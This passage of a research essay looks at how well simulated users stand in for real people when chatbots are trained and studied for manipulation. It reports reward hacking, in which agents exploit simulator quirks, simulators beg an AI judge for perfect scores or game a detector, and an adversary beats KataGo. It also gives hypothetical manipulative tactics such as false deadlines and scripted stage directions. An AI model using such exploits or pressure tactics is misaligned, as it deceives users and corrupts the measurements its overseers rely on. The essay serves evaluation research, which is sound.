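At a temperature of 1.0, two possible next words with probabilities of 60% and 40% keep those probabilities. A temperature of 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales them to total 100%, making them about 98% and 2%. The simulated customer then gives nearly the same reply whenever the agent says the same thing.

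The agent trained with the predictable customer gained reward faster and reached a higher level. It also kept scoring well on τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 earned less reward in training, but its performance with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

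*LOGIGEN* calls this user-simulator hacking. According to the paper, the agent found phrasings that reliably drew extra hints or favorable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. At a low temperature, a phrasing that works once works nearly every time, so training reinforces it quickly. At a higher temperature, the same phrasing sometimes fails, so the agent gains more from habits that work with many different replies. Domain randomization similarly favors robot policies that don't depend on one setting of the simulator.

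Raising the temperature only varies the replies drawn from one model, so the agent can still exploit any weakness that appears in all of DeepSeek-V3.2's likely replies. *LOGIGEN* recommends going further by using several different models as simulated customers, varying the customers' personalities, and including customers who interrupt or make mistakes.

### Trying the trained assistants on people

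GPT-4.1 is another language model, so *LOGIGEN* doesn't show how its agents would do with real customers. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did test their assistants on people. They trained several copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulated user between copies. Two other language models judged each conversation and supplied the reward. The judges were given the user's goal, which the assistant had to work out from the conversation.

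All the simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Suh and colleagues instructed the basic role-player to act as a user with a certain goal. A second version began each conversation with a real person's opening message, and a third added a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient one. The last simulator also began with real opening messages, but the researchers fine-tuned it on the users' side of about 269,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT models.

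In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued from there for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the basic role-player, against the starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
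| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator, against the starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator, against trained on the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

Training on the basic role-player raised the assistant's simulated score considerably but made no detectable difference to people. Training on the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest but detectable improvement. Participants often described that assistant's writing as more personal and natural, though some found it too long.

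The fine-tuned simulator differed from the basic role-player in both its opening messages and its later replies, so the human study can't separate their effects. In an automated test on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations from WildChat users, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained on the second role-player 60% of the time. Both of these simulators had used real opening messages, so the later replies mattered too. WildBench may favor the fine-tuned simulator somewhat because its conversations come from the same service as the fine-tuning data, but the human study doesn't have that problem.

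Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained on. The judges' scores, out of 100, show how much of the improvement carried over.

| Simulator used for the test | Starting assistant | Trained on the basic role-player | Trained on the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with varied personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
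| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, built from later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator did best with every simulator, including the basic role-player, which it had not been trained on. The other assistant beat the starting model by 20 points with the simulator it was trained on, but by only 12 points with the fine-tuned simulator.

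People saw no improvement, even though a 12-point advantage in simulation still looks solid. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, since language models scored the simulated conversations and the people did only writing tasks. But a strategy can evidently keep much of its effect on a second simulator without detectably affecting people.

Making the simulator larger helped only when it had learned from real messages. On WildBench, assistants trained on fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the starting assistant 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. With role-players given varied personalities, the win rate went from 61.3% to 60.0% with a newer 14-billion-parameter model and to 63.3% with a newer 32-billion-parameter one, and both changes are within the margin of error. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming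 more like a typical user.

### Behaviors that simulators miss and invent

Fine-tuning seems to help by exposing the assistant to a wider range of behavior. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured that range for 24 simulators. They took 5,000 real WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, then had each simulator pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user made requests, gave feedback, supplied background and so on, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behavior.

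Let P(c) be the share of real users in cluster c, and Q(c) the share of simulated ones. Mehri and colleagues calculated two divergences:

missed behavior = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)]

invented behavior = Σ Q(c) log [Q(c) / P(c)]

The first is large when simulated users rarely do something that real users often do, and the second when they often do something that real users rarely do. Both are zero if the shares match in every cluster.

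On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two general-purpose models that simulated users most closely, scored 0.260 for missed behavior and 0.256 for invented behavior. Two sets of real users differed by only 0.025 on either measure. The gaps were wider on writing. The two scores were similar for most simulators, as expected, since the shares add up to 100% and a simulator that shows too little of one behavior must show too much of another.

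Mehri and colleagues then looked at which words distinguished the clusters. Gemini was good at simulating users who reject a proposed solution, ask for an alternative or point out errors. It failed to reproduce users who were terse, businesslike or commanding, and it made up enthusiastic ones who exchanged greetings and thanked the assistant profusely.

An invented behavior can cause a false alarm if a policy learns to trigger it. Suppose the gym rewarded its chatbot for every customer who ended the conversation with warm thanks. A simulated customer might thank the chatbot for any friendly message, and the chatbot would appear to have found a powerful way to win people over. There can also be false reassurance when the simulation misses a behavior. If some real customers give in with a curt "fine, whatever" after repeated pressure, and no simulated customer ever does, the simulation will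 understate how well pressure works.

The match isn't exact, because a simulator can lack people's defenses as easily as their weaknesses. A simulator without blunt, suspicious customers may make a pushy chatbot look more effective than it is, which is a false alarm caused by a missed behavior. The measure also covers only how often behaviors occur, not what triggers them, so a simulated population could have the right share of customers who give in but have them give in to the wrong messages.

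The 24 simulators had many of the same gaps. On a measure that combines both kinds of divergence, 30% of the comparisons between two simulators showed a difference below 0.10, but no simulator came closer than 0.246 to real users. Agreement between two simulators is therefore weak evidence that people would respond the same way. Mixing simulators helped a little when they behaved differently. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation reduced the gap with real users from 0.246 to 0.226, whereas mixing Claude Haiku 4.5 with gemma-4-31B-it did worse than gemma alone.

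### When the simulator is the one gaming its reward

Simulators can be trained to be more realistic, but a simulator in training is itself a policy that can exploit its reward. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), who also created the User-Sim Index, encountered this problem in *ODYSSIM* while building OSim, a model of human behavior. They trained OSim on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets. They then used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for 23 tasks, and trained OSim on the specialists' best answers.

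In one task, the models played characters in social situations, and a language model judged the conversation on several points, including the characters' relationship. Some characters began to announce mid-conversation that their relationship deserved a perfect score. Such appeals to the judge appeared in roughly 20 to 25% of cases. Zhou and colleagues added a second language model to detect and penalize them, and the detected rate fell almost to zero. That rate would not include subtler appeals that the detector missed.

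Elsewhere, the judge subtracted points for each error in the model's imitation of a real person's reply. The model learned to write "I'm okay" or "I'm fine", since a reply with almost no content has almost no errors. The researchers replaced the error count with a broader scoring guide and, in the worst-affected tasks, also rewarded replies that resembled the real ones in length and wording. A simulated user that answers "I'm fine" to everything would be especially misleading in a study of manipulation, because every tactic would look harmless.

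With these fixes, OSim did well on τ-bench, which it was not trained on. It scored 93.2 for reactions to errors, almost the same as the 93.5 for people, although DeepSeek-V3.1 still scored slightly higher on the overall index.

Gul and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded UserLM-2.0 for fooling a detector, a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. When they kept the detector fixed, the simulator learned to beat it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Tested with other detectors, that simulator passed as human in only 11.3% of conversations, compared with 42.0% for a simulator not rewarded for sounding natural. When they retrained the detector every 25 steps, the simulator passed in 71.8%.

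Simulated users still fall well short of real ones. Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it conveys at least 80% of what the user wanted, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as repetition, and passes as human on at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 80.2% of real conversations were valid, compared with 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's and 14.1% of the best earlier simulator's. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much more capable model instructed to act as a user, passed as human on a detector in only 10.2% of its conversations.

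### Failing to transfer is not the same as exploiting an artifact

A policy fails to transfer when it works less well on people than on the simulator, whether or not it exploits an artifact. Suppose the gym's chatbot handles angry customers badly because it has practiced only on polite ones. Its skills fail to transfer, but it hasn't exploited an artifact. It would be exploiting one if it got the simulated customer to stay by writing "The customer thinks it over and decides to stay."

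Both problems can make a simulated score too high, but they need different fixes. More varied customers would help the first chatbot. For the second, someone has to find the line that produces the simulated success, remove it from the chatbot's messages, and check that the success disappears. They also have to show that the line doesn't work on people. Kadian and colleagues did something similar for robots when they turned off sliding in the simulator.

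| Study | Trained against a simulator or judge | Tested on people | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, User-Sim Index | Nothing | Yes | Simulated customers are easier to serve |
| Mehri and colleagues | Nothing | Compared with recorded users | Simulators miss some behaviors and invent others |
| Suh and colleagues | Assistants | Yes | Improvement from the basic role-player fails to transfer |
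| *LOGIGEN* | Agents | No | Probable exploitation of a simulated customer |
| Zhou and colleagues, *ODYSSIM* | Simulators | No | Clear exploitation of a language-model judge |
| Gul and colleagues | Simulators | No | Clear exploitation of a fixed detector |

Suh and colleagues attribute their result to a failure to transfer what the assistant learned to real users, because the role-player's predictable, cooperative replies gave it little practice with the confusing or incomplete messages that people send. Some of the simulated improvement may also have come from exploiting the role-player's quirks, but the study doesn't identify a particular trick.

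*LOGIGEN* has stronger evidence of exploitation. The agent's score with GPT-4.1 fell while its training reward stayed high, so the later training was doing harm. If the agent had only lacked practice with other kinds of customer, the score might have leveled off instead. But *LOGIGEN* infers the exploitation from these curves and doesn't isolate the phrases responsible. The clearest cases are the characters who asked for perfect scores and the simulator that padded its messages. In both, researchers could identify the behavior that earned the reward, although it exploited a judge or a detector rather than a simulated user.

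### What this implies for manipulation

These experiments measured whether assistants were helpful, whether agents completed tasks, and whether simulated users resembled people. Although none was designed to measure manipulation, they give good reason to distrust the size of an effect found with a single role-playing model. Williams and colleagues mostly used one, so the success rate of their chatbots' harmful tactics with simulated users is a poor estimate of the rate with people.

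The harmful tactics could still work on people. Suh and colleagues found no average improvement in how people rated writing help, which is a different outcome from whether people are deceived or pressured. Their starting assistant was already trained to be helpful, so it may have had little to learn from a crude simulator. Using a false deadline is much simpler to learn, and a chatbot could discover that tactic with a crude simulator and then use it successfully on real customers.

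Researchers also can't distinguish help from flattery by human preference alone. People chose the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator 58% of the time, and their comments were mostly about the quality of the writing. An assistant that had learned to praise their drafts could in principle achieve the same win rate. To rule that out, researchers would have to measure something other than which reply people liked.

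Researchers also can't correct for the simulators' agreeableness by lowering every estimated effect. A simulated customer who rarely objects will make pressure look too effective, but pressure will look too weak if the customer never becomes frustrated or tired. The net error probably varies by tactic.

Fine-tuning simulated users on real messages may help less with studying manipulation than it did with training a writing assistant. Suh and colleagues used a version of WildChat from which automatic filters had removed toxic conversations. That makes sense for a writing assistant, but it may have removed some of the angry or distressed users who matter most in a study of manipulation. Suh and colleagues also warn of extrapolation error, because an assistant changes during training and can steer conversations into situations that the records don't cover. A chatbot that is learning to manipulate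 is particularly likely to do this.

One suggested precaution is to start from real conversations and let the simulator continue them for only a few turns, before its errors build up. But then the assistant can't learn behavior that takes longer to work. In a study of manipulation, that would exclude tactics such as slowly gaining a user's trust or wearing down a customer with repeated polite questions.

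## Human vulnerabilities that simulated users lack

Simulated users never tire of polite questions, and they lack many other human weaknesses. What a simulator would need to show these weaknesses varies from one to the next.

| What a simulator would need | Vulnerabilities that depend on it | Why standard simulators leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| A body, and time that passes | Fatigue, habit | Episodes last a few turns, and the model never tires |
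| A life outside the chat | Loneliness, lack of money, fear of real consequences | The simulated user has nothing to lose |
| A history with the system | Trust, attachment, dependence | Each conversation starts afresh |
| A clinical condition | Delusion, mania, suicidal thinking | Personas are close to average, and assistant training makes the model sensible |

A simulated user can say it is exhausted, but it doesn't tire, because the same model writes its first reply and its hundredth. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) prompted models to act like people and found that they reproduced familiar human biases accurately, but in most cases did not match how mental load changes those biases. Habits are even harder to simulate because they take weeks of repetition to form, and a simulated conversation lasts minutes.

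Many consequences of a conversation arrive after it ends, and simulated users have no life outside the chat in which to experience them. A simulated user whose persona includes the words "short of money" has no actual rent to pay. If it takes a chatbot's bad financial advice, it usually rates the advice before losing any money, because the episode ends there.

Trust and attachment grow over many conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, describes users who came to depend on the chatbot after telling it their problems and repeatedly receiving support. One user felt sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else to talk to. A researcher can instruct a model to play someone who has trusted the chatbot for a year, but the model then has to guess how that year changed the person.

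Clinical conditions are rare, and simulated users tend to resemble one another. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) measured the ratio of behavioral variation within one user to variation between users. The ratio was about 0.29 for real people and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, so the simulated users were much harder to tell apart. They also lacked real users' negative emotions.

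### Do language models assume that people are sensible?

In a standard psychology experiment on gambles, many people choose a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $12. Someone who maximizes expected value would choose the 50% chance, because it is worth 0.5 × $12 = $6 on average.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) uses 9,831 problems in which people had already chosen between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that maximized expected value. The correlation was 0.90 when GPT-4o made the choices itself, and only 0.48 for people's actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisy, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. GPT-4o came closer to human choices when asked to predict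 what monkeys would do than when asked about people.

When people infer what someone wants from that person's choices, they also tend to assume, mistakenly, that the choices were rational. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.97. A simulated user that is too rational may therefore look realistic to a human reader.

Newer models have become even more rational, at least with gambles. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often each model chose a gamble over a sure amount.

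| Model | Gamble has the higher expected value | Gamble has the lower expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% |

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 Americans on problems chosen to bring out people's departures from maximizing expected value. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, made choices that correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect maximizer, compared with 0.14 for people. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were less rational, but using them doesn't solve the problem, because no leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes much of the difference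 between reasoning and conversational models.

Gambles with stated odds are a narrow test, and these models aren't "too rational" on every task. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. People are more likely to pick the expensive one when the context suggests pleasure, such as a treat after a small success, than when it suggests a practical purchase. The models shifted in the same direction, and on average were more than twice as likely to pick it when the context suggested pleasure.

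Sun and colleagues tested the theory that people do this because a pleasurable context makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes. A model can therefore respond to the same sales pitch as a person but for a different reason, so a small change to the pitch might work on one and not the other.

The models also seem to underrate the role of confusion and emotion. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a game in which players guess what others will guess. ChatGPT and Claude often lost because they expected too much logic from people. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), emotion had no overall effect on how much Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in a game. If the gym used such a model to simulate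 its customers, appeals to guilt might look harmless.

### Dependence that takes weeks to develop

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI studied chatbot use and loneliness by asking 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or free choice).

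People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But the researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, was responsible.

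Some people seemed more susceptible than others. People who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it at the end, and so were people who had used companion chatbots before. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier. These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers measured trust only at the end, so dependence might have caused the trust.

After adjustment for time spent, people assigned personal topics ended up less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, discussing impersonal topics was associated with more dependence. A simulated user based on the intuition that intimate conversation increases dependence would not reproduce these results.

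The experiment was also a mild test. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. After the first week, their average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Other studies fit the idea that averages hide the people most affected. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. However, people who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact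 with people. The study did not assign anyone to use the service, and its statistical correction for people who dropped out may be imperfect.

A programmer could give a simulated user a dependence score that carries over from one conversation to the next, but the rule for updating the score would be hard to write. Existing studies show that dependence is correlated with heavy use, but not how much one supportive message increases dependence or how quickly the effect fades.

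### How many simulated people would include someone in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some users in more than one group.

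These are initial estimates. OpenAI warns that detecting something so rare means accepting false positives to find most of the real cases. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to such users agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. The estimates also cover a single week, so the share of users who show such signs at some point in a year is probably higher.

These signs are rare, but they still involve many people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the earlier rates still held, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives 0.15% for emotional attachment, but the figure comes from OpenAI, so it is not independent confirmation.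 In a newer survey, reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026), nearly a third of adults who had used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

None of these figures shows that a chatbot caused anyone's crisis. Seven lawsuits alleged in November 2025 that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions, according to an Associated Press report cited in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026). A California court has since combined a number of mental-health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court.

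Suppose a researcher draws simulated users at random and hopes to include someone with a rare trait. If a share p of the population has the trait, the chance that at least one of n personas has it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Trait | Share of people | Personas needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
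| One person in 50 | 2% | About 150 |
| Signs of suicidal planning in a given week | 0.15% | About 2,000 |
| One person in 1,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% | About 4,300 |

If a trait affects only one conversation in ten, the researcher needs ten times as many personas to see its effect once. A policy in training would probably need many conversations with such users before it learned to treat them differently.

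The formula also assumes that the simulator can express the trait. If the model playing the users always answers sensibly, p is zero and the researcher will not see the trait, whether they draw 3,000 personas or 3 million. In that case, a large simulation that finds no harm is no more reassuring than a small one.

Random sampling is inefficient even when the simulator works. Researchers can instead deliberately include many vulnerable personas, then weight the results by the real share of such people to estimate the effect on the whole population. This requires the simulator to imitate a vulnerable person convincingly.

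### Simulated patients and delusional users

Several teams have tried to simulate vulnerable users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) created 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, modeled on reported incidents, in which a user's delusion becomes more serious. Language models then scored whether a chatbot confirmed the delusion, helped with something harmful or suggested getting help. This test can show that a chatbot endorses delusions, but not whether the endorsement makes the user worse, because the user's lines are scripted.

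In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 improvised the user's side of 810 conversations with nine chatbots, each lasting up to ten turns. Three psychiatrists wrote the 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission to do something risky. The chatbots behaved worst with the simulated users who had psychosis or mania. They behaved significantly better with a simulated healthy adult who had the same six aims, so the aims alone did not explain the bad behavior.

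The team then asked 27 clinicians to rate 488 of the exchanges. They gave an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% clearly artificial. Their ratings of concern about the chatbot's behavior correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49. The correlation between two clinicians was slightly lower, at 0.41, so the clinicians themselves disagreed considerably.

This is better validation than most simulated users get, but it has limits. A plausible message may not be the one a patient would most likely have written, and readers who expect others to be rational may not notice when a simulated user is too sensible. The model was also instructed to look for ways to make the chatbot fail, which real patients don't usually do, so the failure rate in these conversations is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

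*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) checked its simulated patients with psychological measures. The severity of their alcohol problems matched the assigned severity almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.997), and their names and ages stayed consistent. This shows that the simulated patients stuck to their profiles, which is necessary but doesn't prove that real patients with those profiles would behave the same way. People who rated the simulated patients found them fairly realistic and most often complained about artificial language.

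*AI Psychosis* (2026) built its simulated users' profiles from the posting histories of Reddit users, and identified those prone to delusions by the forums they took part in and the language they used. Forum participation doesn't establish a diagnosis, and the study measured delusional language rather than belief. *SimAI* (2026) used a psychological network model to simulate 42 vulnerable users whose behavior changes over long conversations. The chatbots' failures resembled those that psychologists had found by playing such users. According to the paper, researchers still need to check whether its safety findings hold in expert role-play and, where ethical, in conversations with real users.

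*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of real conversations in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. This supports the simulations' general finding, though it doesn't validate any particular simulated user.

OpenAI's figures suggest how far results in test conversations can differ from those in real use. An update to GPT-5 cut the share of unsatisfactory responses from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health. OpenAI estimated a drop of 65% in real conversations of this kind. For suicide and self-harm, the drops were close, at 61% in test conversations and 65% in real ones. OpenAI has since added tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

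All these projects examine how a chatbot treats a vulnerable user, so they mainly need realistic user messages. An experiment that trains a chatbot to manipulate also needs realistic reactions, because they determine the reward. A simulated patient could describe a delusion convincingly and still be much too easy, or too hard, to talk into stopping medication. None of these checks compared such reactions with those of real patients.

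### Does writing in a vulnerability create a new artifact?

A skeptic could say that writing a vulnerability into a simulated user proves nothing. If a researcher tells a model to play a lonely person who does whatever the chatbot suggests, the chatbot will succeed only because of that instruction.

There is good evidence that traits written into a simulated user's prompt can produce unrealistic behavior. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, told a reasoning model to feel mildly afraid and then offered it gambles. Fear makes people more cautious, but they still respond to the size of the prize, whereas the model almost never gambled, however good the odds. In its reasoning, the model treated fear as a requirement of the task. A gym that tested threats on a simulated customer prompted this way would greatly overestimate their effect.

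A trait assigned to a simulated user can also change unrelated behavior. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, studied simulated users of a movie recommender. One line of the instructions set how active a user was, which should have affected only how long the user kept browsing. When Kim and colleagues changed this line from "low" to "high", the simulated users also accepted movies that didn't suit them. With the same change, one simulator's average satisfaction score rose from 3.06 to 6.51, even when nine out of ten recommendations were bad. By contrast, more active real users give lower ratings on average.

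The objection is therefore right about the size of an effect, but less convincing as a reason to leave vulnerabilities out. A simulator without lonely users also makes an assumption, that loneliness has no effect, and Fang and colleagues' results make that doubtful.

Researchers can make a written vulnerability less arbitrary. Tak and colleagues also induced fear by directly altering the model's internal activity. The model became more cautious but still responded to the odds, as people do, although the effects were smaller and less reliable. Kim and colleagues used each person's history to calculate how well a page of recommendations usually matched that person's tastes, and had the simulated user judge each new page against that standard. This reduced the distortion, but the method adds its own rules, such as always leaving after two poor pages in a row, which might create further artifacts.

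In the gym example, describing a customer's situation would be better than describing her reaction. "You have just finished a night shift" leaves open whether she gives in, while "you give in after five questions" fixes the outcome in advance. The researcher can then make the trait stronger and check for unrelated changes, such as tired customers starting to praise the gym's equipment, which would mean the instruction did more than make them tired.

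## Adversarial tests of user models

When a chatbot learns to keep simulated customers from canceling, researchers have to find out whether it exploited a human weakness or a flaw in the simulator. They can prepare with an adversarial probe, a search for inputs that make the simulator respond in ways no person would.

### Running a probe

1. Freeze the simulator and train a policy on it for one purpose, such as getting customers to stay. The policy's messages don't have to be true, helpful or even coherent.
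2. Collect the highest-scoring strategies and score them again on fresh runs, because some will have won by luck. Then block the best one and train again, since training tends to settle on the first exploit that works.
3. Remove the meaningful content. Replace whatever might give a person a reason or an emotional push to stay, but keep the message's length, tone and format.
4. Replay the original strategies on simulators built from other models or other data.
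5. Show people the exchanges and ask whether anyone would respond as the simulated customer did. Mix in some real exchanges to see how often the judges reject genuine human behavior.

Suppose that half of the gym's simulated customers stay when the chatbot does nothing special. Its two best messages might give these results:

| Message | Customers who stay | With the content removed | Paraphrased | On three other simulators |
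|---|---|---|---|---|
| A discount, then "The customer thinks it over and decides to stay." | 95% | 94% | 51% | 52%, 90%, 50% |
| A false ten-minute deadline | 72% | 50% | 71% | 66%, 70%, 62% |

The researcher removes the content of the first message by replacing the discount with a remark about the lobby carpet, leaving the last line unchanged. Nearly all the simulated users still stay, so the discount wasn't what made them stay. The paraphrase keeps the discount but ends with "I expect you'll decide to stay once you've thought about it." That no longer reads like a script for the simulator to continue, and the effect disappears. The deadline message still works when it is reworded, but stops working when the chatbot instead announces that new towels arrived ten minutes ago.

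The researcher should run some of these comparisons on the simulator before training anything. Messages about carpets and towels should not change the share of customers who stay. If they raise it from 50% to 60%, the simulated customers are drifting toward agreement whatever the chatbot writes, and every other result includes those 10 points.

A paraphrase should have about, but not exactly, the same effect as the original, because people also respond to wording. A curt offer and a warm one are different messages even if the discount is the same. A drop from 95% to 51% is suspicious because a person would see the two versions as nearly equivalent.

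The simulator should reproduce effects that psychologists have repeatedly found in people, at roughly the same size. This is the only one of these controls aimed at false reassurance, since a policy trained on the simulator cannot find a human weakness that the simulator lacks. Researchers should change the details of each classic experiment, because the language model's training data may include the original result, which the model could then reproduce.

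The results that most need checking with people are those on which simulators disagree. If a message raises the share of users who stay by 38, 4, 1 and 5 points on four simulators, the average of 12 means little, and the researcher should find out what is different about the first simulator. Effects of 18, 14, 22 and 16 points are less suspicious. But simulators can also agree because they share a flaw. For example, all four would show no effect from asking a user forty polite questions, which could drive real people away.

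### An exploit that beats champions and loses to beginners

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) ran a search of this kind against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, which plays far better than any human. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query the program's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

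The adversary first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained again. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

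The adversary was bad at Go, though. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the adversary exploits a flaw in KataGo, because a program that had become better at Go would have beaten the amateurs too. The adversary played people as if they were KataGo, however, and may have lost some games for that reason.

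The adversary also did poorly against other superhuman programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even different versions of KataGo had somewhat different weaknesses. But a Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, learned the ring trick, and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked bot based on KataGo. The expert also beat Leela Zero, and other players have used the trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Many programs therefore shared the underlying weakness, even though the adversary's way of exploiting it worked mainly against KataGo.

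For a user simulator, this means replaying a strategy word for word is too strict a test of whether other simulators share the flaw. The line about the customer deciding to stay might fail on a second language model but work when rewritten as a stage direction in italics. The researcher should also let the policy train briefly on the second simulator before concluding that the exploit is specific to the first.

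A strategy that works on every simulator may still not work on people. The ring trick beats at least five Go programs, yet Wang and colleagues describe it as a trap that a human would easily see and avoid. Similarly, the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a basic role-playing simulator improved with other simulators but not with people.

### Why one repair is not enough

After learning of the ring trick, KataGo's developers added examples of it to the program's training. One resulting version won all 50 of its test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version playing at a stronger setting, still by capturing rings.

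In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two new defenses and retested this one after KataGo had trained on more examples. The first new defense alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's kind caused the vulnerability. "Visits" measure how much the defending program searches before each move, and more visits make it stronger.

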